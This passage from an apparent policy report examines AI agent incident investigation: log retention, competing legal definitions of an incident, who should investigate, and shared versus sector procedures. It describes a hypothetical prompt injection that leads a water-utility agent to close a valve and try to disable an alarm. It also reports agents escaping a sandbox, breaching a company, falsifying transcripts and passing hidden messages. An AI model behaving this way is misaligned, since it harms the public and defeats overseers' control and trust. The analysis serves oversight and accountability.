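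Splitting the log would answer much of the privacy objection. The housing association could keep a small core of times, versions, tool calls, permissions, results and hashes for several years. It could store the emails and reasoning text separately, under tighter access controls, and delete them after six months. The core would contain only a hash of each email, so deleting the email would not break the chain. If somebody reported a problem, the association would suspend deletion for the runs concerned.

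If the tenant complained after eight months, the association could prove that its agent had cancelled the visit, but it could no longer show that the scaffolding had cut her email short. This supports the proposal by Ezell and colleagues to keep full logs longer for riskier agents.

A standard could let each sector set these retention periods and still include a test that an auditor can run in any sector. The auditor picks a random action from the retention period and gives the organisation one working day to produce the full entry, verify its place in the chain and start the same version of the agent.

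## When an investigation must begin and who should run it

A complete log is useful only when someone has a reason to open it. In most organisations that reason will come from a law, a contract or an internal rule, each of which must define the events it covers. As of December 2026, the four most important definitions differ even on ordinary cases.

### One closed valve under four definitions

Suppose a water company lets an AI agent plan maintenance and operate some of its valves. A contractor sends in an inspection report to which somebody has added a line of tiny text, telling any AI system that reads the file to close valve 12 for a test. The agent closes it, and 3,000 homes have no water for five hours, until engineers reopen the valve by hand. Meanwhile, the agent tries to silence the low-pressure alarm, which the planted text did not mention, but fails because it lacks permission.

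Under the draft of ISO/IEC 25870, this event is clearly an incident. Garris gives the draft's definition as an "event associated with an AI system that results or can result in harm", and a note includes near misses, so the event would count even if an engineer had stopped the agent in time. This definition suits a database, but it is too broad to trigger investigations, because almost any mistake by an agent that controls valves can result in harm.

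The US guidance covers the agent's attempt to disable the alarm, which did no harm, but not the valve closure that cut off 3,000 homes. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident by the agent's uninstructed conduct and do not require harm to outsiders. They count an attacker's instruction as an instruction, so they do not treat actions that result from a prompt injection, such as closing the valve, as the primary cause of a control incident. The attempt to disable the alarm was uninstructed, because neither the company nor the attacker asked for it. Since the alarm kept working, the attempt is probably a control near miss, which the agencies define as an occurrence that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident.

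Only the log shows whether an attacker made a system misbehave or an agent crossed a boundary on its own, so that distinction is a poor test for deciding whether to read the log. There is still a case for the exclusion. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that the two are very different events, even if the headlines look alike. They also need different remedies.

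Under the EU's AI Act, an event is a "serious incident" only if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) lists them as death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Because indirect causes count, the planted text doesn't affect whether the event qualifies. However, the engineers restored the water within hours, so the disruption was probably not irreversible.

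California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets the highest bar. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about, meaning broadly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident
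- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The closed valve is none of these. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a water company's supplier might escape it by using a smaller model. Matias and Zhang (2026) make this objection to New York's similar RAISE Act in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They argue that computing thresholds cannot account for agents, and that autonomy, tool use and an agent's setting would be better criteria.

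| | What counts | The closed valve | Who has a duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft ISO/IEC 25870 | An event that results or can result in harm | Counts | Left to laws and contracts |
| US Key Practices | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight | Valve excluded; alarm probably a near miss | Nobody, since the practices are voluntary |
| EU AI Act | One of four serious outcomes | Probably does not count | The provider of a high-risk system |
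| California SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception of the developer | Does not count | The developer of a frontier model |

If the closed valve had seriously harmed a dialysis patient in one of the 3,000 homes, it would have been a serious incident in the EU. In California it might have been a loss of control that caused injury, though the law does not define "loss of control". The agent would have acted the same way, and an investigator would have found the same causes.

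In aviation, by contrast, a "serious incident" is an event with a high probability of an accident, such as two airliners nearly colliding. This definition comes from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which contains the rules on air accident investigation set by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. The annex requires states to investigate serious incidents for all but small aircraft, even if nobody is hurt.

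The US definition comes closest to what an investigation of agents needs, because it depends on what the agent did rather than on whether harm resulted. A standard could adopt it without the exclusion and require an investigation whenever an agent takes a significant action outside its operator's limits, regardless of who prompted the action. Investigators would then report the planted text as a finding.

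### Why the Hugging Face breach was not reportable in California

At a State Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office, which receives these reports, later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

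This is plainly right for the parts of the definition that depend on harm, since the breach injured nobody and there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion. The part about deception is harder. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), leaves it out and summarises the threshold as death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore describes the exclusion too broadly in reporting that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

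METR did not report until 26 August, 16 days after Snow spoke, that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. OpenAI says it saw no effect on its monitors' logs. The law would also apply only if there were a materially increased catastrophic risk, so Snow may well have been correct. But nobody could have determined on 10 August whether the law applied without an investigation, and SB 53 would not have led to one.

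A report under SB 53 has four parts: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer has 15 days from discovery to file it, but only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may amend the report later. The law does not require it to find a cause, keep evidence or fix anything after an incident, although large developers must publish a framework describing how they identify and respond to such incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

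From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year. If the breach of Hugging Face fell below the threshold, the first summary may contain very little. The law also provides for a yearly review of which models and developers it covers, but not of the definition of a critical safety incident. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

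### What Article 73 requires

Of the four texts, only the AI Act requires anyone to investigate. Article 73 applies to the provider of a high-risk system, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Hennis gives the time limits as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

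After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authorities. It must not alter the system before informing them, but it does not need their permission to alter it afterwards, and it can replay a copy of the agent as often as it likes. The restriction matters most for well-meant repairs. If the water company's supplier installs a new text filter on the first afternoon, nobody may be able to show later why the old one let the planted line through.

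To meet the deadlines, a provider also has to do some investigating before the formal investigation begins. It cannot establish a likely causal link without looking at the log, and in the most urgent cases it has two days. An organisation that waits until after an incident to decide who may read its logs will probably miss that deadline.

Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. Hennis observes that the provider is told first because it can investigate the system. That reason only partly holds in the water company's case, because the deployer holds the contractor's file and the record of the valve, and the provider may be a small firm that rents its model from another company. The Act requires that firm to investigate but does not give it the means to examine how the model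 was trained.

Article 73 has little practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include parts of the water supply, the amendment that delayed the logging rules also postponed the Act's other main duties to 2 December 2027. Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and the code of practice that OpenAI and others signed in 2025 has deadlines similar to those of Article 73. In December 2026, then, a developer of one of these models must report a serious incident, but the firm that built the water company's agent does not yet have to.

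Even the rules already in force set a high threshold for an investigation. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the agents posting on the German wiki were its own, and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. Hennis compares the episode with the Act's four outcomes and finds only a weak case for harm to property, and none for the other three. Mission Local, citing Reuters, dates the episode to May, two months before the breach of Hugging Face. Agents passing messages through a website would have been worth investigating then, if anyone had noticed.

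### A rule for starting

Under both laws, the deadline runs from when the company learns of an incident. Hoefer uses the false murder tip to show that this puts no limit on how long an incident can go undetected. Anthropic's model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October, so such a deadline covers only the second delay. It can also discourage companies from searching their logs, because a company that finds no incidents has no deadlines to meet. A standard could require searches at fixed intervals and require every report to give all three dates.

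A standard would also need a threshold independent of the company's own severity rating. No organisation can fully investigate everything the ISO definition covers, so a two-level rule seems more realistic. Someone would spend an hour or a day on every recorded event, securing the log and writing down a likely explanation. A full investigation would follow if the event harmed someone outside the company, if the agent bypassed a control or altered a record, if the same behaviour recurred after a fix, or if nobody could explain what had happened.

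An auditor could check each of these conditions. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to open a full investigation by 6 July 2026, after agents took over the package service. That was five days before the breach, which might not have been enough time to prevent it, but the investigators would have had a reason to read the message board.

### The developer

An agent's developer is usually best placed to explain its behaviour. After the Hugging Face breach, only OpenAI could trace the behaviour back through months of training and rerun the models with different instructions. A developer can also begin within minutes, before anyone has signed a confidentiality agreement. California's SB 53 rests on this argument. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes its approach as trusting developers, who hold much of the expertise, to manage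 risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check what they say.

Some developers are organised to respond to incidents. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI describes formal response plans, thresholds for escalation, on-call staff, and coordination among its research, safety, legal and communications teams. The institute found no information on a comparable framework at Google DeepMind. But OpenAI had these plans about seven months before June 2026, when its on-call staff advised that the hacking test did not have to stop.

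That advice also illustrates the conflict of interest. An honest internal inquiry would have to examine the advice and the managers who accepted it, but the investigators would work for those managers. The lawyers and communications staff on the response team have a legitimate role, but it is to limit the company's exposure. OpenAI's report was frank about its models, yet Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that it was still an open question what the company knew and when.

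Matias and Zhang also argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that there are no reliable methods to minimise this. The problem affects every investigator, but it is worse for a developer that uses its own model to read the logs, as Anthropic did when it had Claude review millions of transcripts. If the model fails to recognise some kind of misbehaviour, the reviewer may well miss it too. Using another company's model to review a sample of the logs would be an easy check.

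### An outside auditor

An outside auditor has no past decisions to defend and can bring skills that the company lacks. NIST, NSA and CISA advise choosing one in advance, which is sensible because an auditor who already has a contract and access to the logs can start on the day of the incident.

This arrangement is weak because the company under investigation chooses the auditor and writes the contract. METR and Redwood Research were competent and appeared honest, but OpenAI's terms kept them from examining its safeguards and its own investigation, the subjects it had the most reason to shield from scrutiny.

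Fear of liability has the same effect. As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor can also use a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer a narrow scope, or may hire the auditor themselves to try to keep the findings confidential.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that regulators could approve auditors to help detect misreporting. Auditors who went easy on a client would then risk losing their approval. Approval would do less to address the shortage of qualified people. Few other organisations could have done METR's work, and a regulator that insisted on strict independence might find that nearly everyone qualified had recently worked for a developer or hoped to.

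### The auditors that six companies have agreed to hire

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and should stop it from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent board committee receives the results and makes sure the company deals with any problems.

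The companies set dates at a meeting with the White House task force on 3 December. By the end of the month, each is to form its internal team, publish a timetable for its technical controls and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" (White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold their board committee meetings by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

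As the press describes them, none of these commitments covers incident investigation. An auditor assessing whether controls work would have to consider an escape like July's, and the board committee would have to make sure the company fixed the fault. But no commitment gives the auditor a right to the logs after an incident, a duty to find the cause, or permission to publish. The accord also creates no legal requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

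It would also be a mistake for the same firm to audit a company and investigate its incidents. An auditor who approved a sandbox has a stake in the findings if an agent later escapes from it. The investigator should come from a different firm and should examine, among other things, why the audit missed the weakness.

The task force is working on reporting separately. Hoefer writes that in October it put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents to federal officials. That should get information to the government sooner, but someone would still have to investigate the incidents.

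### A board on the model of aviation

Under Annex 13, the state where an airliner crashes normally opens the investigation, and neither the airline nor the manufacturer leads it. That state needs an investigation authority independent of the aviation regulator and of anyone else who might have an interest in the result. The states where the aircraft was designed, built and registered can send representatives. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent future accidents. Any proceedings to assign blame or liability have to be separate, and the Annex restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes. Investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days and try to publish the final one within a year.

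*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on other industries' systems to propose mandatory, voluntary and public reporting of AI incidents. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published it, also recommends an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

After the Hugging Face breach, such a board could have compared both companies' evidence, studied the whole period from the spring onwards, and interviewed the staff who let the test continue. Nobody did any of these things. The board would also have separated the search for causes from the search for fault. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation, and OpenAI's engineers may now reasonably wonder whether anything they write about the causes will reach him.

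Aviation shows how an AI investigation board could partly overcome a shortage of experts, which is the usual objection to having one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has only a few hundred staff, so it makes the airline, the engine maker and others parties to an investigation. They supply engineers who work under the board's direction, but lawyers and insurers cannot take part. An AI board could use a developer's researchers in the same way, as long as its own staff were skilled enough to notice when the researchers misled them. Hiring such staff on government salaries would be difficult, but the board would not need many.

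Other features of aviation carry over less well:

- Airliners seldom crash, but agents are already producing more incidents than a board could handle. It would have to take a handful of cases a year.
- A wreck lies in one country. An agent may run in one, attack a server in a second and store its files in a third, and Annex 13 has no rule for deciding which of them would lead.
- A type of aircraft stays in service for decades, so a report after a year is still useful. A model may be obsolete by then, although the way its developer designs tests probably is not. A preliminary report after 30 days would matter more for AI than it does for aviation.
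- The final report on a crash rarely helps anyone cause another. A report on how agents escaped might, at least until every company with the same package service had repaired it.

The last difficulty also affects where a government puts the board. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that states build the capacity to track threats from AI systems and take countermeasures. A body with that mission would probably classify much of what it learned, and other developers would then repeat the same mistakes. A board inside a regulator might have to investigate whether the regulator's own weak rule or careless approval helped cause the incident.

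### Seven recommendations from GovAI

In September 2026, Zaheed Kara of GovAI made seven recommendations to policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic. Each has some support from the incidents of 2026 and at least one practical problem.

| Recommendation | What happened in 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make reports of near misses mandatory | OpenAI saw agents scanning its internal network two weeks before the breach | There are many near misses, and companies will draw the line in different places |
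| 2. Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The best-documented incidents arose in testing | Many tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour, so much of what they find is expected |
| 3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI set the scope of METR's work | Few people can do it |
| 4. Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it | An escaped agent can avoid labels |
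| 5. Specify what data developers must preserve | The link to OpenAI depended on files that responders had copied | Logs contain personal data and trade secrets |
| 6. Test safe harbours that encourage early, candid reports | Companies disclosed mainly by choice | Victims may lose a remedy |
| 7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Agents were back on the internet days after OpenAI's repair | Details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers |

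Covering tests and specifying data look like the easiest changes to adopt, since both mostly need clear drafting. A rule on testing could apply only once an agent reaches something outside its sandbox. That would have covered the breach, the visa applications and the probing of Epoch AI's website, without producing many reports about agents hacking their assigned targets.

Independent investigation is harder and probably depends on safe harbours, which are rules that protect a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions, such as reporting promptly. IAPS argues that protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme could address their reluctance to disclose. SB 53 offers less protection. It exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, but the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, can share them with state agencies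 and the federal government.

The drawbacks of a safe harbour depend on what it protects. If it shielded a company from claims for the harm itself, Hugging Face might have had to pay for its own clean-up, and a developer could gain immunity just by emailing a prompt report. A narrower safe harbour would protect only the report. US law already does this for air accidents by barring the NTSB's reports from lawsuits for damages, while letting plaintiffs prove the same facts in other ways. The narrow version seems clearly better for agents, though it should not apply to a company that hid or destroyed records. Kara's proposal to begin with a pilot makes sense because nobody has measured whether AI developers would report more under either version.

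Matias and Zhang argue that transparency efforts will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting incidents and analysing them, and they also want strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest. None of this legislation would supply those standards by itself. A standards body cannot create a board, compel a witness or grant immunity, but it can require every investigation report to state who chose the investigators, who paid them, who set the scope and the period, what the company withheld, and whether anyone on the team had approved the system or its restart. The corrective action clause of ISO/IEC 42001, which leaves the organisation to find the cause itself, would be a natural place to refer to such a rule.

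## One procedure for every sector or one for each

Hospitals, brokerages and software companies could all use a rule that every investigation report must name who chose and paid the investigators. It is less clear whether they could share the rest of a procedure.

### One failure in three industries

Suppose a software company asks its coding agent to tidy up a small, widely used library that converts dates. The old version read 05/02 as 5 February, but the new one, released on 11 January, reads it as 2 May. The next day, a hospital's scheduling agent that uses the library books a patient's scan for May, almost three months late. A broker's trading agent also uses it, and expects a contract to expire in May. When the contract expires on 5 February, the agent treats the missing position as an error and sends 400 orders in 90 seconds to replace it.

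Supporters of a single procedure can point out that the hospital and the broker need the same evidence: the text each model received, its software versions, and its tool calls. If the hospital followed a health procedure and the broker a financial one, each could close its case with an accurate finding about its own agent while the library went on misreading dates for everyone else. The software company might also receive two differently worded requests for evidence and have kept the records for only one.

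Developers have reason to want one procedure for every sector, because the same commercial agent may book appointments, check invoices and write code, and its developer can't build a different log for each customer's industry. In its guide to IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, IEC (2004) similarly expected common principles to make supply chains more efficient for companies that sell components to several sectors.

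Small industries may have the most to gain from a shared procedure, because some, such as theatres and housing associations, will probably never have an investigation standard of their own. IEC wrote its standard partly for such users, since one of the standard's two stated objectives is to cover systems for which no product or sector standard exists.

### What a hospital needs and a broker does not

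Supporters of separate procedures argue that the same mistake by an agent can cause different harm in different sectors. IMDA treats a wrongly scheduled meeting as easy to put right, but warns that a wrong medical appointment may affect a patient's health.

The broker also has to stop its agent within seconds, whereas the hospital may not notice the error for weeks and then has to find every other patient whose date the library changed. The two organisations answer to different authorities. Medical confidentiality limits who may read the hospital's log, while a financial regulator may insist on seeing the broker's.

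General wording can also be too vague to audit. *Serious Incident Root Cause Analysis (RCA) For AI & Autonomous Technologies* (AAT-16.10) is one of 1,534 controls in the Secure Controls Framework's catalogue for organisations in any industry. It calls for an investigation after a serious incident involving AI in operation. The investigation must document a root cause analysis, a risk assessment of the incident, and the corrective actions taken, including measures to prevent a recurrence.

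This single sentence covers both causes and corrective action. But the control doesn't define "serious incident" or set a minimum for the analysis. The hospital could produce all three outputs without examining the library, by writing that the agent chose the wrong date, that the risk was low, and that staff had corrected the booking and would check dates in future. The word "operational" may also exclude incidents that arise in testing.

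The control is vague more because it is short than because it is neutral. A committee could require investigators to list everything that had changed since the agent last did the task correctly. That requirement would apply in any industry, an auditor could check it, and it would have led both the hospital and the broker to the library. The case for separate procedures is therefore strong for severity, deadlines, access to records and reporting, but weak for the causal analysis, which depends mostly on the agent.

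### IEC 61508 and its descendants

Safety engineers faced the same choice in the 1990s, when the IEC was drafting its general standard. Wilson and Black (1997), in *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications*, report that most of the difficulties were non-technical. Countries differed in their laws on risk and their relationships with regulators, industries differed in their practices, and people worried that existing plants would have to meet the new rules.

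IEC chose to have one general standard, with sector standards based on it. It made the general standard a "basic safety publication", which other IEC committees must use in their own standards wherever they can. IEC defined safety integrity levels in the general standard, but left each sector's committee to specify which level an application needs. The committee for process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, took the draft and replaced its terms with ones that plant staff would recognise but, according to Wilson and Black, kept the basic structure and concepts.

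Versions of IEC 61508 came out for nuclear power in 2001, the process industry (IEC 61511) in 2003 and machinery in 2005, according to CLEARSY's *The IEC Standard and its derivatives*. Europe's railways had three related standards by 2003, and the car industry's ISO 26262 followed in 2011. IEC 61508 did not apply to medical equipment that complied with its own standard, IEC 60601.

According to IEC, a sector version of IEC 61508 uses the sector's own terms, can have simpler requirements because the committee knows the usual practice, and may spare end users from having to consider IEC 61508 at all. The last advantage is considerable. Lecture slides from the University of Bremen describe IEC 61508 as "considered to be hard to understand" and advise engineers always to use the most specific standard.

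Car makers and machine builders no longer share a scale for grading safety functions. Car makers use grades from A to D, while machine builders use safety integrity levels or "performance levels". The Association for Advancing Automation's *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety* warns that these grades are not interchangeable, because engineers derive and test them differently. A supplier that moves a car component into a factory machine may have to do further safety work. Some of the difference is justified, since the car scale considers whether a driver can regain control. Still, *Mapping to IEC 61508 software developed to ISO 26262* describes a push to reuse safety work across industries, which would be easier if the scales matched.

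EE World's *What's the difference between IEC 61508 and 61511 and ISO 26262* cautions that the editions can also diverge. When the third edition of the parent standard, IEC 61508, comes out, each sector committee will have to decide whether and when to follow it.

Sector versions also take a long time to produce. Work on the process version had begun by 1997, so it took at least six years. A sector that waited that long for rules on agents would receive them several generations of models too late. For agents, it seems better to publish short annexes with the main text and let sectors add detail without changing the definitions or the scale.

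### Five ways to write for every sector

#### Triggers that depend on what the agent did

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard*, published in 2025, defines an AI incident by the harm it causes, such as an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of human rights. People in different sectors will disagree about how much harm counts as an incident, but they are less likely to disagree about whether an agent used a tool without permission or altered a log.

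A trigger limited to unauthorised actions is sector-neutral but incomplete. IMDA distinguishes unauthorised actions from erroneous ones, such as booking the wrong date. The scheduling, trading and coding agents may all have stayed within their permissions, so this trigger could miss the whole incident. A standard would also need to cover harmful errors and near misses.

#### Requirements stated as outcomes

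Early readers of the IEC 61508 draft thought it demanded many new documents. The working group therefore removed every document title and instead required organisations to record and retain the information, as Wilson and Black describe. A standard for agents could likewise require organisations to keep enough information to establish what the model received, without specifying a chat transcript or a screen recording.

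IEC 61508 allows several ways to comply on many points that its drafters disputed. Wilson and Black warn that these options are not necessarily equal and may not all satisfy the law in every country. An auditor therefore needs to test the outcome, for example by asking the organisation to reconstruct one of an agent's runs.

#### Severity scales that each sector fills in

A committee can fix the number of levels and their general meaning, and leave the examples to each sector. This table is an illustration:

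| Level | Meaning everywhere | Hospital | Broker | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrected before anyone relied on it | Staff fix a date the same day | The firm's own limit blocks an order | A reviewer rejects a change |
| 2 | Harm that the organisation can reverse | A routine visit is a week late | The firm repays a client in full | Customers restore data from a backup |
| 3 | Harm that nobody can reverse | A late scan worsens a patient's outcome | A loss bankrupts a client | A customer loses data for good |

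IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, applied a similar scale to its IT support agent. Dayos asked how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier, and the agent handles them without an engineer. The agent doesn't handle the roughly 10% in the highest tier, which include security changes. A hospital could ask the same three questions and get very different answers.

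An incident that crosses sectors may have several levels. The group drafting IEC 61508 had a similar problem with failures that could harm both people and the environment. Wilson and Black thought the simplest solution was to apply the higher level, though the group had not yet agreed. Under that rule, the software company would investigate the date library at level 3 if the late scan had harmed the patient, even if its own losses were trivial.

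#### A common core with annexes

The core contains what every organisation must do, and an annex adds what one sector needs. Annexes need authors who know the sector. The draft of IEC 61508 included several "risk graphs", charts for choosing a safety integrity level. One came from the machinery industry, and Wilson and Black warned that it might not suit process plants. The working group intended each sector standard to supply its own risk graph.

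Committees can test a core against the information sectors already collect. Garris lists the schemes that he and his colleagues had compared by May 2026 with the draft of ISO/IEC 25870, which covers the contents of incident reports. They include US and EU schemes for medical products, the US consumer safety agency's form for unsafe products, two security catalogues, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Garris presents the draft as a complement to these schemes. The list has nothing from finance or transport, so the broker has less reason than the hospital to expect a good fit.

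#### References to existing duties

A text can refer organisations to the rules their sector already has. Secure Controls Framework's *Serious Incident Reporting For AI & Autonomous Technologies* requires organisations to report to the relevant authorities "in accordance with mandated reporting timelines". In May 2026, CISA and other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK took a similar approach in joint guidance on agents, which advises organisations to align their management of agent risks with existing cybersecurity frameworks (CISA, 2026).

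Article 73 of the AI Act narrows its reporting duties for some providers. If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, the provider reports to the AI authorities only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries fall under the EU's medical device rules. The same limit applies to providers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. This avoids duplicate reports, but the people who monitor AI may hear little about injuries from medical AI.

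Each clause that refers to an existing duty needs a default for organisations that have no such duty. A theatre, for example, may have no mandated timeline, so a clause that only refers to one would require nothing of it.

### What current texts on agents cover

IEEE has a general project and an industrial one. *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (P3709, 2025) will specify a technical framework for agents in commercial use, and its scope names no sector. *Standard for a System Architecture of Industrial Intelligent Agents* (P3945, 2026) will map industrial equipment that complies with IEC 62264, a standard for connecting factory systems with business systems, to agents that can work together.

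Neither scope mentions incident investigation. A companion project, P3945.2, comes closest. It covers "secure, interoperable, and auditable interaction" between agents and their tools, which could give factory investigators good records of tool calls.

The two projects belong to different committees, and neither scope refers to the other, so they don't have the parent-and-child relationship of the IEC 61508 family. An agent that orders spare parts and adjusts the machine that needs them could fall under both. If the two standards specified different logs, an investigator would have to reconcile them for a single run.

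Singapore has one framework for organisations in any sector. IMDA accounts for differences between sectors through risk factors, such as how much error a field can tolerate and whether actions are reversible, and through case studies from organisations including a bank, a drug company and a property developer. It advises organisations to make sure that nobody can delete the records of failures and problematic runs. This advice can apply in any sector and is fairly easy to test, but it is not a requirement, and the framework has no procedure for analysing the records.

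The *AI technical standard* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency covers one sector, government, though government agencies do everything from paying benefits to running laboratories. It has three layers: statements of what agencies have to do, criteria that are either required or recommended, and explanatory notes that offer ways to comply. This structure lets an auditor tell what is compulsory and lets a small agency meet the same criterion differently from a large one.

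The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 39* requires agencies to assign each incident a severity level, define protocols for root cause analysis, and take corrective and preventive action. They must also comply with the government's existing security rules. The standard doesn't specify what the protocols should contain, and it leaves incident management to each agency's processes.

The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced its *Agentic AI addendum* in June 2026. The addendum requires agencies to assign a human to be accountable for an agent's decisions, and its suggested measures include records that trace this accountability back to the agent's actions. For monitoring, it suggests a "control tower" with error tracing and audit trails.

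The addendum's section on shutting agents down could hinder an investigation because it requires agencies to ensure that the tools, logs and resources unique to each agent "are properly removed or repurposed". The main standard has a criterion on retaining compliance records, but an agency might not count an agent's activity log among them. Staff who quickly retired a misbehaving agent could therefore delete the evidence while following the instructions. Adding a sentence that suspends deletion during an investigation would fix this.

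### A model clause and three agents

The following clause on preserving evidence is an illustration and doesn't come from any published standard.

1. The organisation shall preserve evidence when an agent acts outside its permissions, or when an action within them causes harm or could readily have done so.
2. During every run, the organisation shall store the agent's inputs, tool calls, results and software versions where the agent cannot alter or delete them.
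3. Within 24 hours of learning of the event, the organisation shall suspend deletion of the affected records. It shall keep them until someone has checked that the corrective action worked.
4. The organisation shall copy the records before it changes the agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions. If waiting would prolong harm, it shall act first and record what it lost and who accepted the loss.
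5. The organisation shall give its investigators access to all of these records and log each access.
6. If a law already governs any of these records, the organisation shall follow that law and name it in the case file. This clause shall apply to everything the law leaves out.

Applied to the date library, the clause works without an annex in 11 of 18 cases:

| Part | Hospital scheduling agent | Trading agent | Coding agent |
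|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 2. Storage | Holds | Annex: accuracy of clocks | Holds |
| 3. Deletion | Annex: routine retention | Holds | Annex: routine retention |
| 4. Changes | Annex: taking over bookings | Holds | Holds |
| 5. Access | Annex: patient data | Holds | Holds |
| 6. Existing law | Annex: medical-device rules | Annex: brokers' records | Holds |

Part 2 matters most to the software company because coding agents often run in a temporary environment that erases itself when the task ends, long before a customer could complain. The broker needs precise timestamps. Its agent sent four or five orders a second, so a log that recorded only whole seconds would make it hard to match each order with the exchange's record. A finance annex should specify how accurate the clocks must be.

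Part 3 comes too late if the hospital routinely deletes the agent's inputs after 30 days. The agent made the booking on 12 January, and if a nurse notices the error on 15 March, 62 days later, there will be no inputs left to preserve. A health annex should set a minimum period for routine storage, based on how long such errors usually go unnoticed.

The hospital also needs an addition to part 4, which allows for harm caused by waiting but not for harm caused by stopping. Switching off the scheduling agent could delay other patients, so the annex should require staff to be ready to take over bookings. The broker can use the exception unchanged by cutting off its agent at once and recording what it lost.

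Under part 5, the hospital's investigators would read referral letters that contain diagnoses, so a health annex would have to specify who may see the letters in full. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency suggests using a separate auditable explanation where an agent's reasoning might reveal personal information. That protects patients, but the explanation might leave out the misread date.

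Part 6 needs the most detail in finance. *Control 3.4*, from an online set of controls for AI agents in financial firms, lists several US rules relevant to incident records, including SEC Rule 17a-4 and FINRA Rule 4511. A finance annex should specify which of an agent's records these rules cover, because a rule written for orders and correspondence may not clearly cover a system prompt. For the hospital, the annex should explain how to tell whether scheduling software counts as a medical device. The software company may have no such law to follow, in which case the whole clause applies.

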